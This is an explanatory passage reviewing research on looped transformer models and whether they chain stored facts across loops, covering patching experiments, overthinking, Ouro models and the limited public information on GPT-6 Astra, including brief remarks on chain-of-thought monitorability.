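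These results also limit what a one-loop readout can establish. In the same eight configurations, Massoli and colleagues applied the models' own output step after one loop, and models trained only on the final answer did worse than guessing. But the facts were in those models' weights, and the models recalled them by the end. A composed answer that is missing after one loop could likewise be a memorised answer that appears later. Interventions on the bridge entity are better evidence because they test what the final answer depends on.

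### Longer chains and too many loops

In April 2026, another group of researchers released looped models trained on much longer chains of invented facts. In their experiments, ordinary transformers struggled to combine isolated facts, but looped ones learned to do so in three stages. They first memorised the training questions, then answered new questions about combined facts, and finally learned to combine isolated facts too.

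This seems to contradict the 8.3% that Fu and colleagues measured for plain looping, but their test was harder. The April experiments used a single network of entities and kept only 5% of its facts out of composed training questions. An isolated fact could therefore lead to an entity that had often been a bridge in other questions, and so had a form the next loop could use. No entity in Fu and colleagues' second set had ever been a bridge.

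Running more loops at test time also let the April models answer chains longer than any they had trained on. Memorised answers can't explain this, since the models had never seen answers to chains of that length. But too many loops made predictions worse, a problem the researchers call overthinking, which limited how long a chain the models could answer. One plausible reason is that the layers apply the same operation whether or not the chain is finished, so a model has to learn to leave a finished answer unchanged. A looped model that fails on a composed question may therefore have had too many loops rather than too few.

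A loop is not the same as a hop, either. One of the released models trained with a different number of loops from batch to batch. According to Massoli and colleagues, it reached 80% accuracy on six-hop chains after two loops and on 12-hop chains after five. The other always trained with six loops, and needed four and six. (The first model had also trained on longer chains. When Massoli and colleagues retrained both kinds on chains of up to 13 hops, varying the loops gave no consistent advantage.)

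The repeated stack has only four layers, so a model that completes six hops in two loops does so in eight layers. A single pass must often complete several hops, each using a fact available in a later layer than the previous hop used. Training therefore probably leaves some facts available at more than one depth within the four layers, even though the model could manage with one copy by looping more.

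### Redirecting a chain partway through

Massoli and colleagues found that the entities in these chains became readable in the right order, loop by loop. To test whether the six-loop model used these entities, they patched its hidden states on ten-hop chains it had not seen in training.

Each patch involved two questions with different starting entities but the same remaining relations. Suppose one chain has reached France and the other Italy, and both continue with "capital" and then "mayor". The researchers transferred only the part of the hidden state that identifies the entity, at the token for the relation that had produced it:

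$$h' = h + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

where $P$ keeps the directions that a trained probe uses to tell entities apart. If the model is chaining, it should carry on from Italy to Rome and then to Rome's mayor. If it has a stored link from the original starting entity to the final answer, the patch should make little difference, since the starting entity's token stays the same.

The model continued from the new entity. One loop after patches at the start of loops two to four, the probes ranked the next two entities of the new chain first in 81–98% of cases. The final answer followed the new chain in 79–99% of cases, depending on the loop. For patches in loops two to five, this was 68 to 82 percentage points more often than with an equal number of random directions of the same size. In the first loop, random directions produced the new answer 51% of the time, so that result is weaker evidence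 of the entity's own effect.

A donor's hidden state might also contain its final answer, as the hidden state at "Colosseum" might contain "Rome". Massoli and colleagues could largely rule this out. After patches in the first four loops, the new answer ranked first in at most 0.4% of cases before the fifth loop and in 77–98% of cases in the fifth. The patch seems to have triggered further lookups rather than supplying the final answer.

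They also patched in donor states from chains that had reached the same entity through different relations. This preserved the original answer in 99.57–99.87% of cases. The remaining hops therefore depended on which entity the model had reached, but hardly on how it had got there. Chaining requires this, whereas a direct link from the first entity to the answer does not.

The experiment used only pairs in which the probes had read every entity up to the patched point with high confidence, so it covers only chains that the model was already following well. It also tested only one trained model, with a vocabulary of 217 symbols. Within those limits, the result is some of the clearest evidence of latent multi-step reasoning over stored facts.

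### Later loops in a model trained on ordinary text

The Ouro models were trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, which makes them a more realistic case. Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, studied the versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Each prompt listed the box that each of four people had and the colour in each box, and ended with a question like "What color is in Bob's box?" The bridge entity is the box, and random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

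After one loop, both models answered at least 95% of the single-step questions correctly, but the 1.4B model answered only 58% of the two-step questions correctly and the 2.6B model only 65%. After three loops, those two-step scores were 94% and 99.5%. The later loops therefore helped mainly with combining facts.

Mu and Wang traced much of this gain to the attention queries at the end of the prompt. A query is the vector that determines which earlier tokens an attention head draws on. Inserting the third loop's queries at the same layers and heads in the first loop corrected 90% and 97% of the questions that the model got wrong after one loop and right after three. Queries from a different question corrected only 24% and 21%, which is close to chance. Biran and colleagues counted back-patching as a success if any pair of layers worked, whereas Mu and Wang fixed a single procedure in advance.

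The late queries could contain either the box to look in or the answer itself. To test which, Mu and Wang inserted queries from a second prompt, in which the boxes held different colours and Bob had a different box. The two models then gave the original prompt's colour for that box in 45% and 48% of cases, and the second prompt's answer in only 13% and 8%. In another 35% of cases, the larger model gave the colour on the line where the second prompt's answer had appeared, so it may partly track positions in the list rather than boxes.

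The experiments show that later loops can redirect a search once an earlier step has a result. They don't show a model consulting its feed-forward blocks a second time, because these facts were in the prompt. The effect was weaker on natural two-hop questions. Late queries corrected some errors in the 2.6B model but none in the 1.4B model, and swapping queries did not redirect either model through a new bridge entity. Nobody seems to have tested a looped language model of this kind on questions that combine stored facts and exclude shortcuts as strictly as SOCRATES does.

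### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra may be the most capable looped model so far, but OpenAI has disclosed little about its design. Shortly before Astra's release in September 2026, The Information reported that the model uses looping. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that OpenAI loops part of the model. OpenAI researchers called the coverage alarmist and said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

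Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not give a number of layers or loops, but promised more details later. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. Pachocki's statement resembles a limit on this depth.

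Such a limit matters for monitoring, but it is weak evidence about whether Astra can reuse stored facts. A model that runs 64 layers once is about as deep as one that runs 32 layers twice, but only the second can retrieve a fact from a layer it has already run. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, without mentioning looping. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder, for reasons he says don't depend on changes in architecture.

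Astra's high scores on long chains of facts are what one would expect if looping helps, but they can't show that it does, because Astra and Sol differ in much more than their architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the new model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Scores had also risen sharply between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, before anyone reported looping in a frontier model. Better training might give a model more copies of useful facts in later layers, or more consistent bridge entities, and either could improve chaining without looping.

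Isolating the effect of looping would take a comparison like the one Fu and colleagues made, at a much larger scale. OpenAI could train two models on the same data, one looped and one with separate layers of equal total depth, and ask both the same composed questions. It could then replace the bridge entity between loops and check whether the answer changes to match. Outsiders can't run that second test without Astra's weights.
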